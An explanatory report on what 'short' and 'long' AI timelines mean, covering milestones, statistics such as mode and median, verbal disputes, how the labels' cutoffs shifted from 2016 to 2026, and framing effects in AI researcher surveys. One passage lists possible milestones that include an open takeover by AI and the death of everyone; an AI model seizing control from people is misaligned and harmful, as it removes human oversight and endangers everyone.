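# What "short" and "long" AI timelines mean, and whether the labels can support a debate

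## What a claim about AI timelines contains

An AI timeline is a person's set of probabilities for the date by which AI will reach some stated level of ability, or have some stated effect on the world. AI researchers, forecasters and people who worry about the technology's risks usually use the phrase in a shortened form. Someone "has short timelines" if they expect the event early and "long timelines" if they expect it late. Others give a number, such as a two-year or ten-year timeline. This shorthand saves time among colleagues who already know one another's views, but it gives a stranger very little to agree or disagree with.

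A timeline predicts when a particular event, its milestone, will happen. Three milestones are the most common. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work, though definitions differ on how much of the work and how well. Transformative AI is defined by its effect, a change in the world comparable to the industrial revolution. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

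### The parts of a complete claim

In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) set out his expectations after someone had misread them. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, and in his most likely scenario it arrives in 2031. These estimates are conditional on there being no catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, and no international pause on AI research. He adds that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. His claim therefore contains a milestone, dates, a probability for each date, conditions, and an indication of how far the view is his own.

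Leaving out the milestone causes the most obvious confusion. Readers of *The case for AGI by 2030* argued over what Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had predicted, and one quoted his reply to an interviewer who asked in 2023 when AI would reach something like human level. "It depends on the thresholds," Amodei began. He thought a model that could pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation might be two or three years away, which is a much weaker claim than that AI would by then do most people's jobs.

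A comparison of two people's timelines can fail if it doesn't specify a milestone. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts several milestones, including an "automated coder", which could replace the whole coding staff of a company building AGI, and a later AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A commenter on the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) compared his own dates with those of Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters. He expected the automated coder sooner than Lifland did and the expert-level AI later, so which of them has shorter timelines depends on the milestone.

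Conditions are easier to overlook. Alexander's numbers assume no international pause, yet he gives about a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed one before humans lose the ability to stop a hostile AI. Anyone who repeats "50% by 2034" without that assumption may credit him with an earlier date than he holds. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project conceded that it had not made clear whether it was forecasting when milestones would actually arrive, or when they would arrive if nothing such as government intervention slowed the work down. Its supplementary materials implied the first, while some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed the second. The group now makes forecasts that hold if things go "as fast as is technically feasible". Since even forecasters who publish their parameters in spreadsheets left this unclear, casual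 speakers presumably often do too.

A forecaster may report a model's output or an "all-things-considered" view, which also allows for the model's faults and other people's opinions. In December 2025, the model's median date for the automated coder was late 2030 under Lifland's own settings. His all-things-considered median was mid-2032, mostly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found and thought a shortage of training data might slow progress. A reporter could quote either date as Lifland's.

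Deferring to other people, unlike correcting for error, makes forecasts depend on one another. Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo needed to estimate how fast AI's boost to programmers' speed was growing. Corrected survey figures suggested that the boost was doubling about every three and a half months. According to AI Futures Project, he used five months instead, partly because two researchers he respects, including Lifland, thought the growth was slower. Alexander in turn sides with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's earlier ones. When the three men's forecasts are close, they should therefore not be counted as three independent estimates. Deference can also make a view unstable. A participant in the dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?* admitted that his median for superintelligence had ranged from decades to single-digit years, depending on whom he had talked to most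 recently.

### One belief, three dates

Even if the milestone and conditions are fixed and a forecaster is reporting her own view, she can give several different dates without changing her mind. The forecaster and her numbers are invented for this example.

| When AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 14% | 24% |
| 2029 | 11% | 35% |
| 2030 | 9% | 44% |
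| 2031 | 7% | 51% |
| Around 2036 (spread over 2032 to 2040) | 24% | 75% |
| Around 2066 (spread over several decades) | 15% | 90% |
| Never | 10% | |

Her mode, the single most likely year, is 2028. Her median, the year in which the running total passes 50%, is 2031. She might also quote a mean, the average of the possible dates weighted by probability. To calculate it, she has to leave out the 10% she gives to "never". The remaining dates, counted in years after 2027 and multiplied by their probabilities, add up to 8.92. Dividing by 0.9 gives 9.9 years, or about 2037. At the end of 2026, she can truthfully say that she has a two-year, five-year or roughly eleven-year timeline.

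The dates come out in that order because the distribution is lopsided. AGI cannot arrive earlier than now, but it can arrive very late, and very late dates raise the mean a lot. About two thirds of the 8.92 comes from the 15% around 2066. If she moved that 15% thirty years later, her mean would go from about 2037 to about 2042, but her mode and median would not change. Real forecasts have this shape too. Alexander's most likely scenario is three years earlier than his median. Lifland's all-things-considered forecast for the automated coder gave a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His 80% interval, which runs from the first of those dates to the last, therefore starts about five years before the median and ends more than fifty years after it.

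*What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* (Lewis, 2026), a short post on the forum LessWrong, explains why the invented forecaster must leave out "never". The ordinary mean multiplies every possible date by its probability and adds up the results, and "never" has no date to multiply. If "never" is placed at infinity, the mean is infinite however small the probability, and if it is given no value, the mean is undefined. Using some remote year as a stand-in does not help, because the mean then depends almost entirely on which year she happens to choose. If she writes the year 3000 for "never", her mean becomes 2133, and if she writes the year 10,000, it becomes 2833.

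Lewis guesses that most people who quote a timeline mean the median, since the forecasting sites and surveys that define their figures generally use it. That seems right for published forecasts but less certain for conversation. One reader replied to *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* that he usually thinks in modes, and that this makes his timelines look shorter.

The post also recommends giving one's probability that AGI never arrives, at least when it isn't negligible. This is good advice because a median date exists only for someone who thinks AGI is more likely than not to arrive eventually. A mean that covers only the cases where AGI arrives can mislead much more. Someone who gives a 10% chance to AGI in 2028 and a 90% chance to its never arriving has a conditional mean of 2028, but it would be odd to say that this person has short timelines.

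### "Short" compared with what?

Even a clear median does not settle whether a timeline is short. "Short" is what linguists call a gradable adjective, like "tall", "long" and "young". Kennedy's *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics* describes one analysis in which "tall" relates a person to a height and is true when the person is at least that high. "Six feet tall" gives the height, but when a speaker just says "tall", the listener has to find a standard in the context. Likewise, a listener who hears "short timelines" has to supply a cutoff in years.

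The standard often comes from a comparison class, the group of things against which the speaker is measuring. A professional basketball player can be tall, and so can a three-year-old whom people mistake for a schoolchild, but it would be strange to say that they are both tall (Erlewine, *Degree semantics*, 2017). Speakers rarely name the class, and philosophers call an unnamed class "unarticulated" (*Unarticulated comparison classes*, 2010).

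Alexander's forecast shows how much this matters for timelines. He worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025, and says his timelines were already a bit longer than those of the group's median member. He also describes the research organisation Epoch as the smartest people he knows with late timelines, which implies that his own are earlier. His median of 2034 is therefore long compared with the *AI 2027* group's timelines and short compared with Epoch's.

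The comparative form is less likely to mislead. "Kim is taller than Lee" is true or false whatever counts as tall, and "her median is earlier than his" is equally clear. Confusion can arise when people turn a comparison into a description. Kennedy imagines two people standing side by side, one 1.75 metres tall and the other 1.5. A speaker can refer to the first as "the tall one" even if nobody would otherwise call that person tall. Similarly, in a debate between someone who expects AGI in 2045 and someone who expects it in 2090, people will naturally describe the first as having short timelines. If they use the same label outside that debate, listeners may think the person expects AGI within the next few years.

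### Barring the word

We need a way to tell whether two people who use these labels disagree about AI or only about the labels. Philosophers have a general method for such disputes. David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), starts from a puzzle of William James's, in which a man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. The puzzle is whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "goes round" means passing to the squirrel's north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, then behind it, then to its left. Once people draw this distinction, they have nothing left to argue about.

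Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises entirely because the parties disagree about what an expression means. In an example close to the subject of this report, one person calls Michael Jordan tall, meaning tall for an academic, and another denies it, meaning tall for a basketball player. To detect such disputes, Chalmers proposes the "method of elimination", in which the parties stop using the contested word and look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. The dispute is substantive if they find one and probably verbal if they can't.

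The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) had already given similar advice in *Taboo Your Words*, named after a party game in which players must describe a thing without saying its name. He is stricter than Chalmers in that he wants speakers to avoid synonyms and newly invented labels too, and to describe what they expect to observe. In one of his examples, a group of futurists is asked whether artificial intelligence will exist in thirty years. At least half will say yes and believe they agree, but if they have to say what they expect to see without using the term, the consensus may disappear. Chalmers also allows that agreement can be merely verbal.

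For timelines, the test means replacing "short" or "long" with an event, a date and a probability. Suppose the invented forecaster says her timelines are short, two years, and a friend says his are long, more than a decade. Each is then asked how likely it is that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by the end of 2031. If both say 51%, they may well hold the same beliefs and have quoted different statistics, the mode in her case and the mean in his. If she says 51% and he says 15%, they really disagree, and they now know roughly by how much. If he says 40% instead, the dispute is partly verbal, in Chalmers's terms, because they still disagree but by much less than the labels suggest. And if the two had started out agreeing on "short", with 2031 as their shared median, the test might show that she was forecasting AGI and he was forecasting superintelligence.

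Chalmers offers the method as a heuristic and admits an exception. If a language has only one word for something basic, such as a single moral term, barring that word may leave people unable to state a real disagreement. The exception should seldom matter here, because English has many other ways to talk about jobs, machines and years. A more practical difficulty is that many people who use the labels have never settled on a date or a probability. When they cannot restate their view without the labels, we can conclude at most that they have not yet made a claim definite enough to dispute, not that the dispute is verbal.

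## The dates people have meant by "short" and "long", 2016 to 2026

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, asked people on LessWrong with "long (i.e. 20+ year) timelines" what they expected from the 2020s. He suspected that many of them also foresaw a decade of exciting progress in AI, but without anything very dangerous or transformative. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the wording, arguing that calling twenty years "long" presents a fairly radical view as the normal one. Readers may conclude that informed people generally expect AGI sooner than that, although nobody has shown that they do.

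Kokotajlo replied that the same complaint applies to the label "short", which people used for his own view. Calling ten years "short" also assumes a normal view, in which AGI arrives later. He thought that the people whose opinions deserved respect had medians between two and forty years away, and that those who expected AGI more than fifty years away were rare among specialists and "pretty silly". Twenty years is roughly the middle of his range, so "20+" covered the later half.

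Ngo answered with a published figure. Ajeya Cotra had written a long report on transformative AI in 2020 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Ngo thought it the most comprehensive investigation of the question, perhaps the only one. By his reading it gave a median about 35 years away and a 35% chance of more than fifty years. Surveys of machine-learning researchers gave later dates still. (The two men remembered the report differently. Kokotajlo thought its median was 2050, and Ngo checked and found 2055.)

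Kokotajlo was right that both words assume a standard, but Ngo had better evidence for his standard. Ngo could cite a median in the 2050s, which makes ten years and twenty years both look early. Kokotajlo was comparing dates with the views of people he considered reasonable, a group nobody else could inspect, and he admitted that there was no consensus the public could check. He also thought that public discussion made early dates look rarer than they were, because people who expected AGI within fifteen years often kept quiet about it or were evasive about their reasons, thinking the arguments might be dangerous to spread. When he had polled readers of an earlier post, their "inside views" gave earlier dates than their all-things-considered views. This is weak evidence, as he acknowledged.

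Kokotajlo proposed that everyone stop using both terms and give numbers instead, and Ngo agreed. Kokotajlo promised to "taboo" the two words, a technique of Yudkowsky's from 2008, and added a note to his question recommending that others write "20+ year" and "<10 year".

Elsewhere in the same discussion, defining the terms clarified a disagreement, as Chalmers would predict. One participant expected people to still be working for pay at the end of the 2030s, and had thought this meant he and Kokotajlo strongly disagreed about timelines. But he was measuring timelines to when AI fundamentally transforms the world, while Kokotajlo was measuring them to a "point of no return", after which people's plans can no longer change much. Kokotajlo expected daily life to look fairly normal until then. Their remaining disagreement was about how early that point would come.

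Kokotajlo has mostly kept his side of the agreement. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project publish years with probabilities. They still speak of timelines getting longer or shorter, but that comparison needs no cutoff. His recommendation to everyone else did not catch on. In 2022 a member of the effective altruism movement asked what numbers lay behind the "super-short" timelines that were alarming many others in the movement. Several hundred people seemed to have changed their minds, but the dozens whose opinions the questioner had read almost never gave a figure. They might have meant ten to twenty years, five to ten, or even two to three. Someone replied with a list of forecasts, from which the questioner gathered that the median for superhuman AI was ten to twenty years away. If that reading was right, "super-short" in 2022 included dates that Kokotajlo had been calling "long"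 a year before.

### When twenty years was a bold claim

In April 2025, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, described the older usage in her essay *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, she recalls, people with "short timelines" argued that there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within our lifetimes, perhaps within ten or twenty years. They wanted to start preparing at once because preparations might take decades. People with "long timelines" answered that there was no evidence that very advanced AI would arrive in, say, the next thirty years, and that it made more sense to work on existing problems such as bias and surveillance. Toner thinks this was a sensible debate because each side's dates led to a different conclusion about what to do.

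To show how much argument the early view then needed, she cites a post with an 8,500-word defence of a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. In that post, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) explained why Open Philanthropy would make the risks of AI a priority. His milestone was transformative AI. A system would probably qualify, for instance, if it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 for about what it cost to employ people. He put the chance of this within twenty years at 10% or more. He was only fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support 10%, but highly confident that it would support at least 1%.

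He found little useful evidence in surveys and trends, so he relied heavily on conversations with three young researchers, who had been listing the main unsolved problems in AI. The list did not look very long, and none of the problems clearly needed decades of trial and error. One of the researchers was Dario Amodei, whose own dates have since become a standard example of short timelines.

Karnofsky did not call his estimate, a 10% chance within twenty years, a short timeline. He listed "long timelines" among the features that made the question nearly impossible to forecast. But his estimate was a strong claim compared with the much later dates he was arguing against. He quoted Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, who had said that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years and that he saw no productive way to work on something so far off.

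It was also a claim about an early possibility, not about the most likely date or the median. Karnofsky gave more of his distribution in 2021, in *Where AI forecasting stands today* on his blog, Cold Takes. He still put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%, but he put it at about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100, so his median was nearly forty years away. Kokotajlo was using "long" that year for anything over twenty years. By that usage Karnofsky had a long timeline, although he had also made Toner's model case for taking early dates seriously. Both descriptions are fair, because the case for early dates rests on the 10% point of his forecast and the "long" label on the 50% point.

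### How ten to twenty years became "long"

By 2025, in Toner's view, the labels had come to mean nearer dates. She writes in her essay's subtitle that the prospect of human-level AI in the 2030s "should be jarring", and her point is that expecting it then had become the cautious position. The philosopher Toby Ord describes the change in *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He writes that people with short timelines now mean the next few years, and that many staunch proponents of long timelines expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years, which by Toner's account used to count as a short timeline.

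The range of opinion among people who follow AI closely had also narrowed. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, reported in June on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that some of his guests expected AGI in two years and others in twenty. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to handle a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices, and even odds that by 2032 it would learn on the job as easily as a human in any white-collar work. He described himself as pessimistic about transformative AI in the next few years and especially optimistic about the following decades. A reader who had helped write *AI 2027* went through Patel's dates and seriously disagreed only with the one for on-the-job learning, which he expected by the end of 2028.

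In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the same podcast that AGI was about a decade away. Many listeners heard this as a pessimistic forecast. Karpathy later explained that he was pessimistic compared with the people one meets at AI parties in San Francisco but optimistic compared with the growing number of outright sceptics. He thought that ten years should sound like a very bullish forecast, and that only the surrounding hype kept it from sounding like one.

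Not everyone had moved the boundary that far. In a LessWrong discussion that year, a writer proposed that the people most worried about AI re-evaluate their beliefs in 2028 if nothing terrible had happened by then. A commenter objected that this made no sense as a test, because most people he knew with "reasonably short timelines" thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, and an uneventful 2028 would hardly count against them. When asked for a cutoff, he said he would stop calling someone's timelines short at roughly fifteen years. The writer had not known this, having heard almost entirely from people worried about the next few years. Both were describing the same community, but their ideas of a typical "short" date differed by five years or more.

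Ord names one person for each end of the debate. His example of "very short timelines" is Amodei, who wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". A month later Amodei described the equivalent of a new country of highly intelligent people, which he thought would arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and almost certainly by 2030. The years match, but "possibly" is much weaker than "most likely", and quoting only the years hides the difference.

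Ord puts Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch, at the other end, with a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The two forecasts are hard to compare directly, because Amodei gave the most likely years and a near-certain limit for one event, while Erdil gave the median for another. Even so, the choice of statistic can't explain away the gap between 2030 and 2045, since Amodei thought it almost certain that his event would happen by 2030. The labels add only the suggestion that 2045 is a late date to expect AI to take over all remote work. Erdil has said that his twenty years would seem aggressive to most people in the world, but that people in AI often treated one to ten years as the default and expected others to justify departing from it. Ngo had worried about this impression of consensus four years earlier, though the labels may have had little to do with creating it.

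### After November 2026

Several well-known commentators changed their dates sharply in November 2026. Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that early in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI that equals the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it plausible in 2027.

Patel starts from mathematics, where AI systems had gone from failing at four-digit addition to solving famous open problems within about three years. They succeeded mainly on well-defined problems whose answers can be checked, and there is little sign yet that they can ask profound new questions. This is a serious limitation in mathematics, because mathematicians care a great deal about new concepts. Patel thinks it matters less in AI research, where companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training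 cheaper or the resulting model smarter, and can find out by trying it. He therefore expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and then to produce so much progress in a single year that expertise in every other field follows soon after. As evidence that this process has begun, he cites METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of AI's help with research.

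In his bets of June 2025, Patel gave even odds of AI learning on the job as humans do by 2032. He now expects AI to equal the best experts in everything by 2030. Because the new event is also more demanding, reporting only that his timelines went from seven years to three would understate how far he has moved.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and formerly ran AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, went further in an interview that Patel published as *Paul Christiano* (2026). He saw maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. Like Karnofsky's 2016 claim of at least a one-in-ten chance within twenty years, this pairs an early date with a probability below one half. Neither number is a median. Christiano may expect superintelligence to take more than a year, so it would be wrong to say he had "one-year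 timelines".

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, discussed the interview in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026), a title that recalls Toner's. He says he has been shortening his own timelines again because monumental changes "may well happen within months rather than years". Toner's essay, published the previous year, had used "crazy short" to describe long timelines, with dates in the 2030s.

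The milestone people have in mind has also changed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, an overview of that month's changes of mind, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that people who talk about timelines now usually mean the time until some form of superintelligence. He also lists other milestones they may mean, including an effect on the physical world, the end of human involvement in AI research, an open takeover by AI and the death of everyone. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that superintelligent AI, as usually defined, would very probably be transformative, but that AI might be transformative without being superintelligent. The milestone people now expect within a few years is therefore at least as demanding as the one he cautiously gave a 10% chance by 2036, so expectations have changed by more than the dates alone suggest.

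Not everyone has joined the shift. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people are reacting too quickly to METR's findings. The report concerns how far AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It doesn't cover whether an AI that excels at AI research will soon excel at everything else, a point on which many forecasters disagree. He also suspects that a growing supply of computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration that others attribute to AI itself. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) takes up a blunter objection from a reader who said he used AI at work all day and "this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel replied that he too thinks current models learn too poorly to take over all white-collar work.

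Erdil, whom Ord chose as a good example of long timelines, is still on the late side, but by much less than before. In a conversation with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives 2040 as his median for full automation. He also sees about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, a forecast that would have sounded extreme from anybody in 2016. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much the two agreed.

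The table lists these uses in order. Where a speaker gave only a number of years, the dates are counted from the year of the statement.

| When | Label | What it described | Years ahead | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | "short", as Toner later described that side | Karnofsky: at least a 10% chance of transformative AI | up to 20 | by 2036 |
| Before ChatGPT | "long", as Toner recalls it | no sign of very advanced AI | over 30 | after 2046, counting from 2016 |
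| 2020 | "long", by Kokotajlo's cutoff of 2021 | Cotra's median for transformative AI | about 30 | about 2050 |
| 2021 | "long" | Kokotajlo's question on LessWrong | 20 or more | 2041 or later |
| 2022 | "super-short" | guesses at what alarmed effective altruists had in mind | 2 to 20 | 2024 to 2042 |
| April 2025 | "long" | human-level AI, as former sceptics now expected it | 10 to 20 | 2035 to 2045 |
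| 2025 | "short" | a LessWrong commenter's outer limit | about 15 | about 2040 |
| October 2025 | heard as pessimistic | Karpathy on AGI | about 10 | about 2035 |
| 2026 | "very short" | Forethought's example, Amodei in January 2025 | 1 to 2 | 2026 to 2027 |
| 2026 | "long" | Forethought's example, Erdil on remote work | about 20 | 2045 |
| November 2026 | "shorter" | Patel on AI that equals experts in every field | about 3 | by 2030 |
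| November 2026 | "shorter" | Christiano: a one-in-three chance of superintelligence | 1 | by November 2027 |
| November 2026 | no label | Erdil's median for full automation | 14 | 2040 |

These statements come from individuals who happened to give numbers, so they show that a cutoff was in use in a given year but not how common it was. Finding that out would require recording what each speaker meant in a large sample of posts and interviews from the whole decade, which no well-known study has done.

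### What happened to 2036

In 2016, Karnofsky needed a long essay to defend a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Someone who accepted exactly that estimate at the time might reasonably have called her timelines short. If she has never revised it, then at the end of 2026 she gives 10% to the next decade. Erdil gives 20% to roughly the next two years, for an event that is probably harder to achieve. She is now more sceptical than Erdil, the standard example of someone with long timelines, and listeners will badly misunderstand her if she still calls her view short.

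The same thing happens to someone whose median has been 2036 all along. In 2016 that date was twenty years off, at the outer edge of what Toner remembers as short. In 2021 it was fifteen years off, between Kokotajlo's two replacement categories, "<10 year" and "20+ year". In 2025 it was eleven years off, which was short to the LessWrong commenter but long by Toner's account at the time. By late 2026 it was less than ten years off and close to the estimate that Patel had just given up as too late.

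A median forecast of 2036 has drifted towards "long" since 2016 because many speakers lowered their cutoff for "short" faster than the years went by. If the cutoff had stayed the same number of years ahead, the forecast could only have moved towards "short", since its date gets closer every year. How far the word has shifted depends on whose usage one follows. Toner's older use of "short" reached twenty years ahead, to 2036 if one counts from 2016, while Amodei's near-certain limit, 2030, is now four years ahead. On those two figures, the cutoff fell by sixteen years in ten. The LessWrong commenter's limit fell only from twenty years to fifteen, and its calendar date moved later, from 2036 to 2040.

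A reader of Toner's essay objected that long timelines had become short only among "people the author knows about in tech circles". He wrote that two months earlier someone had asked a room of leading computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them. They laughed, and one answered "not in our lifetimes". The reader conceded that the physicists might not know what current AI could do, but he thought people in technology were equally ignorant of current physics and likely to underestimate how hard the work is.

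The anecdote is weak evidence about when AI will be able to do physics. People asked about their own replacement may laugh for several reasons, and their answer was about employment, which may change much later than capabilities do. The objection is correct about language, though. Everyone in the table works on AI, writes about it, or worries about it professionally or nearly so. A physicist who heard in 2025 that some expert had "long timelines" would probably have pictured a date after her own retirement, while the expert might have meant 2037. People outside the field now regularly hear the phrase in public discussion of AI.

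### "A long AI timelines guy"

People also use the labels to sort one another into camps, and dates matter even less when they do. In April 2022 the researcher Matthew Barnett publicly offered to bet against people with short timelines. By the end of the year, he wrote in *Updating my AI timelines* (2022), he felt that others saw him as "a long AI timelines guy", which he had never intended. He had meanwhile shortened his own timelines. He had concluded from ChatGPT that language models could reason better than he had thought, a model he had built gave a median of 2037, and nearly everyone else was moving to earlier dates. He tried to discount other people's shift for bandwagon effects but still gave it some weight.

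His new median was 2047 and his mode was around 2035. He was forecasting the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, or some event of similar importance. He thought AI might be highly capable, general and dangerous well before then, so his dates for AGI could be "quite a lot shorter". He also allowed for regulation, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that he was fundamentally wrong about the subject when setting the median. If none of these applied, he was weakly inclined to bet on transformative AI before 2039.

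Barnett's view thus included 2035, 2039 and 2047, plus an unstated earlier date for AGI. Counted from the end of 2022, his mode was about twelve years away and his median about twenty-four. The mode falls within what Toner remembers as the short range, while the median is long by the cutoff Kokotajlo used in 2021. He could have joined either side with the same probabilities, but his offer to bet against one had placed him on the other.

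One reader replied by asking how many people with long timelines were still around, and counted himself as one. He had never explicitly worked out his own dates. He was sure only that they were much later than the forum's average, with significant weight on "never", and that the next few years would show the average to be wrong. Tadepalli also refers to "people who have long timelines" without mentioning dates. He means those who doubt that AI will spread quickly from AI research to other fields, which is a belief about how progress works, though it usually goes with later dates.

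Kokotajlo answered the reader with a year-by-year story of the period to 2026 that he had written in 2021, and asked which parts the reader disputed. The reader accepted much of it but expected smaller effects on the economy. He noted that at the end of 2022 he still couldn't get a language model to order him a USB stick online. Kokotajlo expected that to work fine by 2024. The reader did not think such systems would be effective at any task on their own by then, so they now had a disagreement they could check.

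## How the wording of a question moves the date: researcher surveys and Metaculus

Kokotajlo and his reader could check their disagreement because they had named an event, a language model ordering the USB stick. Surveys and forecasting sites give many people the same description of an event and ask for years and probabilities, so nobody has to guess what "short" means. But the answers depend heavily on the description. AI researchers gave dates almost seventy years apart for two descriptions of what looks like a single event, and people who quote the results often leave the description out.

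### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 survey, the largest of the three. The team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered $50 for a survey that took about sixteen minutes. They received responses from 2,778 people, or 15%. To keep the survey short, they asked only a random subset of participants most of the questions.

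In the survey, 1,714 respondents answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as existing "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 answered a question about "full automation of labor", defined as the point "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation counts as fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human ...". Both groups were told to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

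Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The dates below are the years in which the average curve reaches 10% and 50%, so they describe the group's pooled opinion.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task, 10% | Every task, 50% | Every occupation, 10% | Every occupation, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
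| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The gap between the two 50% dates appeared in the first survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the results, put full automation of labor 122 years away. The gap has been more than sixty years in every survey since. In the fourteen months between the second and third surveys, which included the release of ChatGPT, the all-tasks date moved thirteen years earlier. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made about five times as much difference.

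The all-occupations date is also less stable. It moved 26 years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 48 years earlier in the 2023 survey. Small samples may explain some of this, since only 97 people answered the question in 2016 and 202 in 2022. Researchers may also have no settled opinion about the 22nd century.

### Why the answers lie so far apart

Respondents put the date when all jobs could be automated 69 years after the date when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Since jobs consist of tasks, all jobs should be automatable no later than that earlier date. Each person saw only one of the questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the two dates make little sense together as the view of a group.

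Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap. If the two definitions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the way the question was presented changed the answers, but calling it that doesn't explain why they changed. The researchers do point to some differences between the questions, and the preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists more of them than the journal version.

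Only the all-tasks group read an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The all-occupations group may have been allowing for wars and other disasters, but this is unlikely to be the main reason for its later dates. Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows that the all-occupations curve does not reach 20% until 2051, so that group gave less than 20% for 2047, when the all-tasks group gave 50%. For the instruction alone to explain that gap, the all-occupations group would have needed to see a chance of roughly 60% or more that something would seriously disrupt science within 24 years, and AI researchers are probably not that pessimistic.

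The preprint also suggests that respondents thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The survey provides some evidence against this. It asked the all-occupations group to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts and media (39). Automating most of these jobs doesn't depend on better robots. Many respondents seem to have named work similar to their own.

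A third suggestion is that people answered about adoption despite the instruction not to. Some respondents surely did misread the question during a sixteen-minute survey, since readers with much more time have made the same mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes the full-automation estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which contradicts the survey's wording. Language models drafted most of the review and its human authors checked and revised it, but the error remained.

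The remaining difference is that the all-occupations group considered particular jobs first. Before the general question, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for a hard-to-automate job they had chosen themselves, so each of them already had a difficult example in mind. The all-tasks group answered without this preparation and could easily have read "every task" as "tasks in general".

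Other answers in the same survey support this explanation. Respondents who considered solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, put it 27 years away, compared with 24 years for "every task". The job of AI researcher also got a later date than "every task", even though "every task" includes both the mathematics problem and the researcher's work. People seem to give later dates when they are considering a hard case, whether the question is about tasks or occupations. A future survey could easily test this by leaving out the preliminary jobs for half of the respondents.

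We can't tell from these results which group was closer to the truth. Thinking of hard cases may correct a careless early date, or it may make people underrate a technology that keeps solving hard cases. Mathematics gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously, since AI systems have already solved famous open problems, as Patel describes, more than twenty years before the date the respondents gave.

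### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

Grace and colleagues also varied whether respondents supplied years or probabilities. Half the respondents received probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and supplied the years. The other half received fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and supplied the probabilities. A person with definite beliefs should give matching answers either way, because both kinds of answer are points on the same curve of probability over time.

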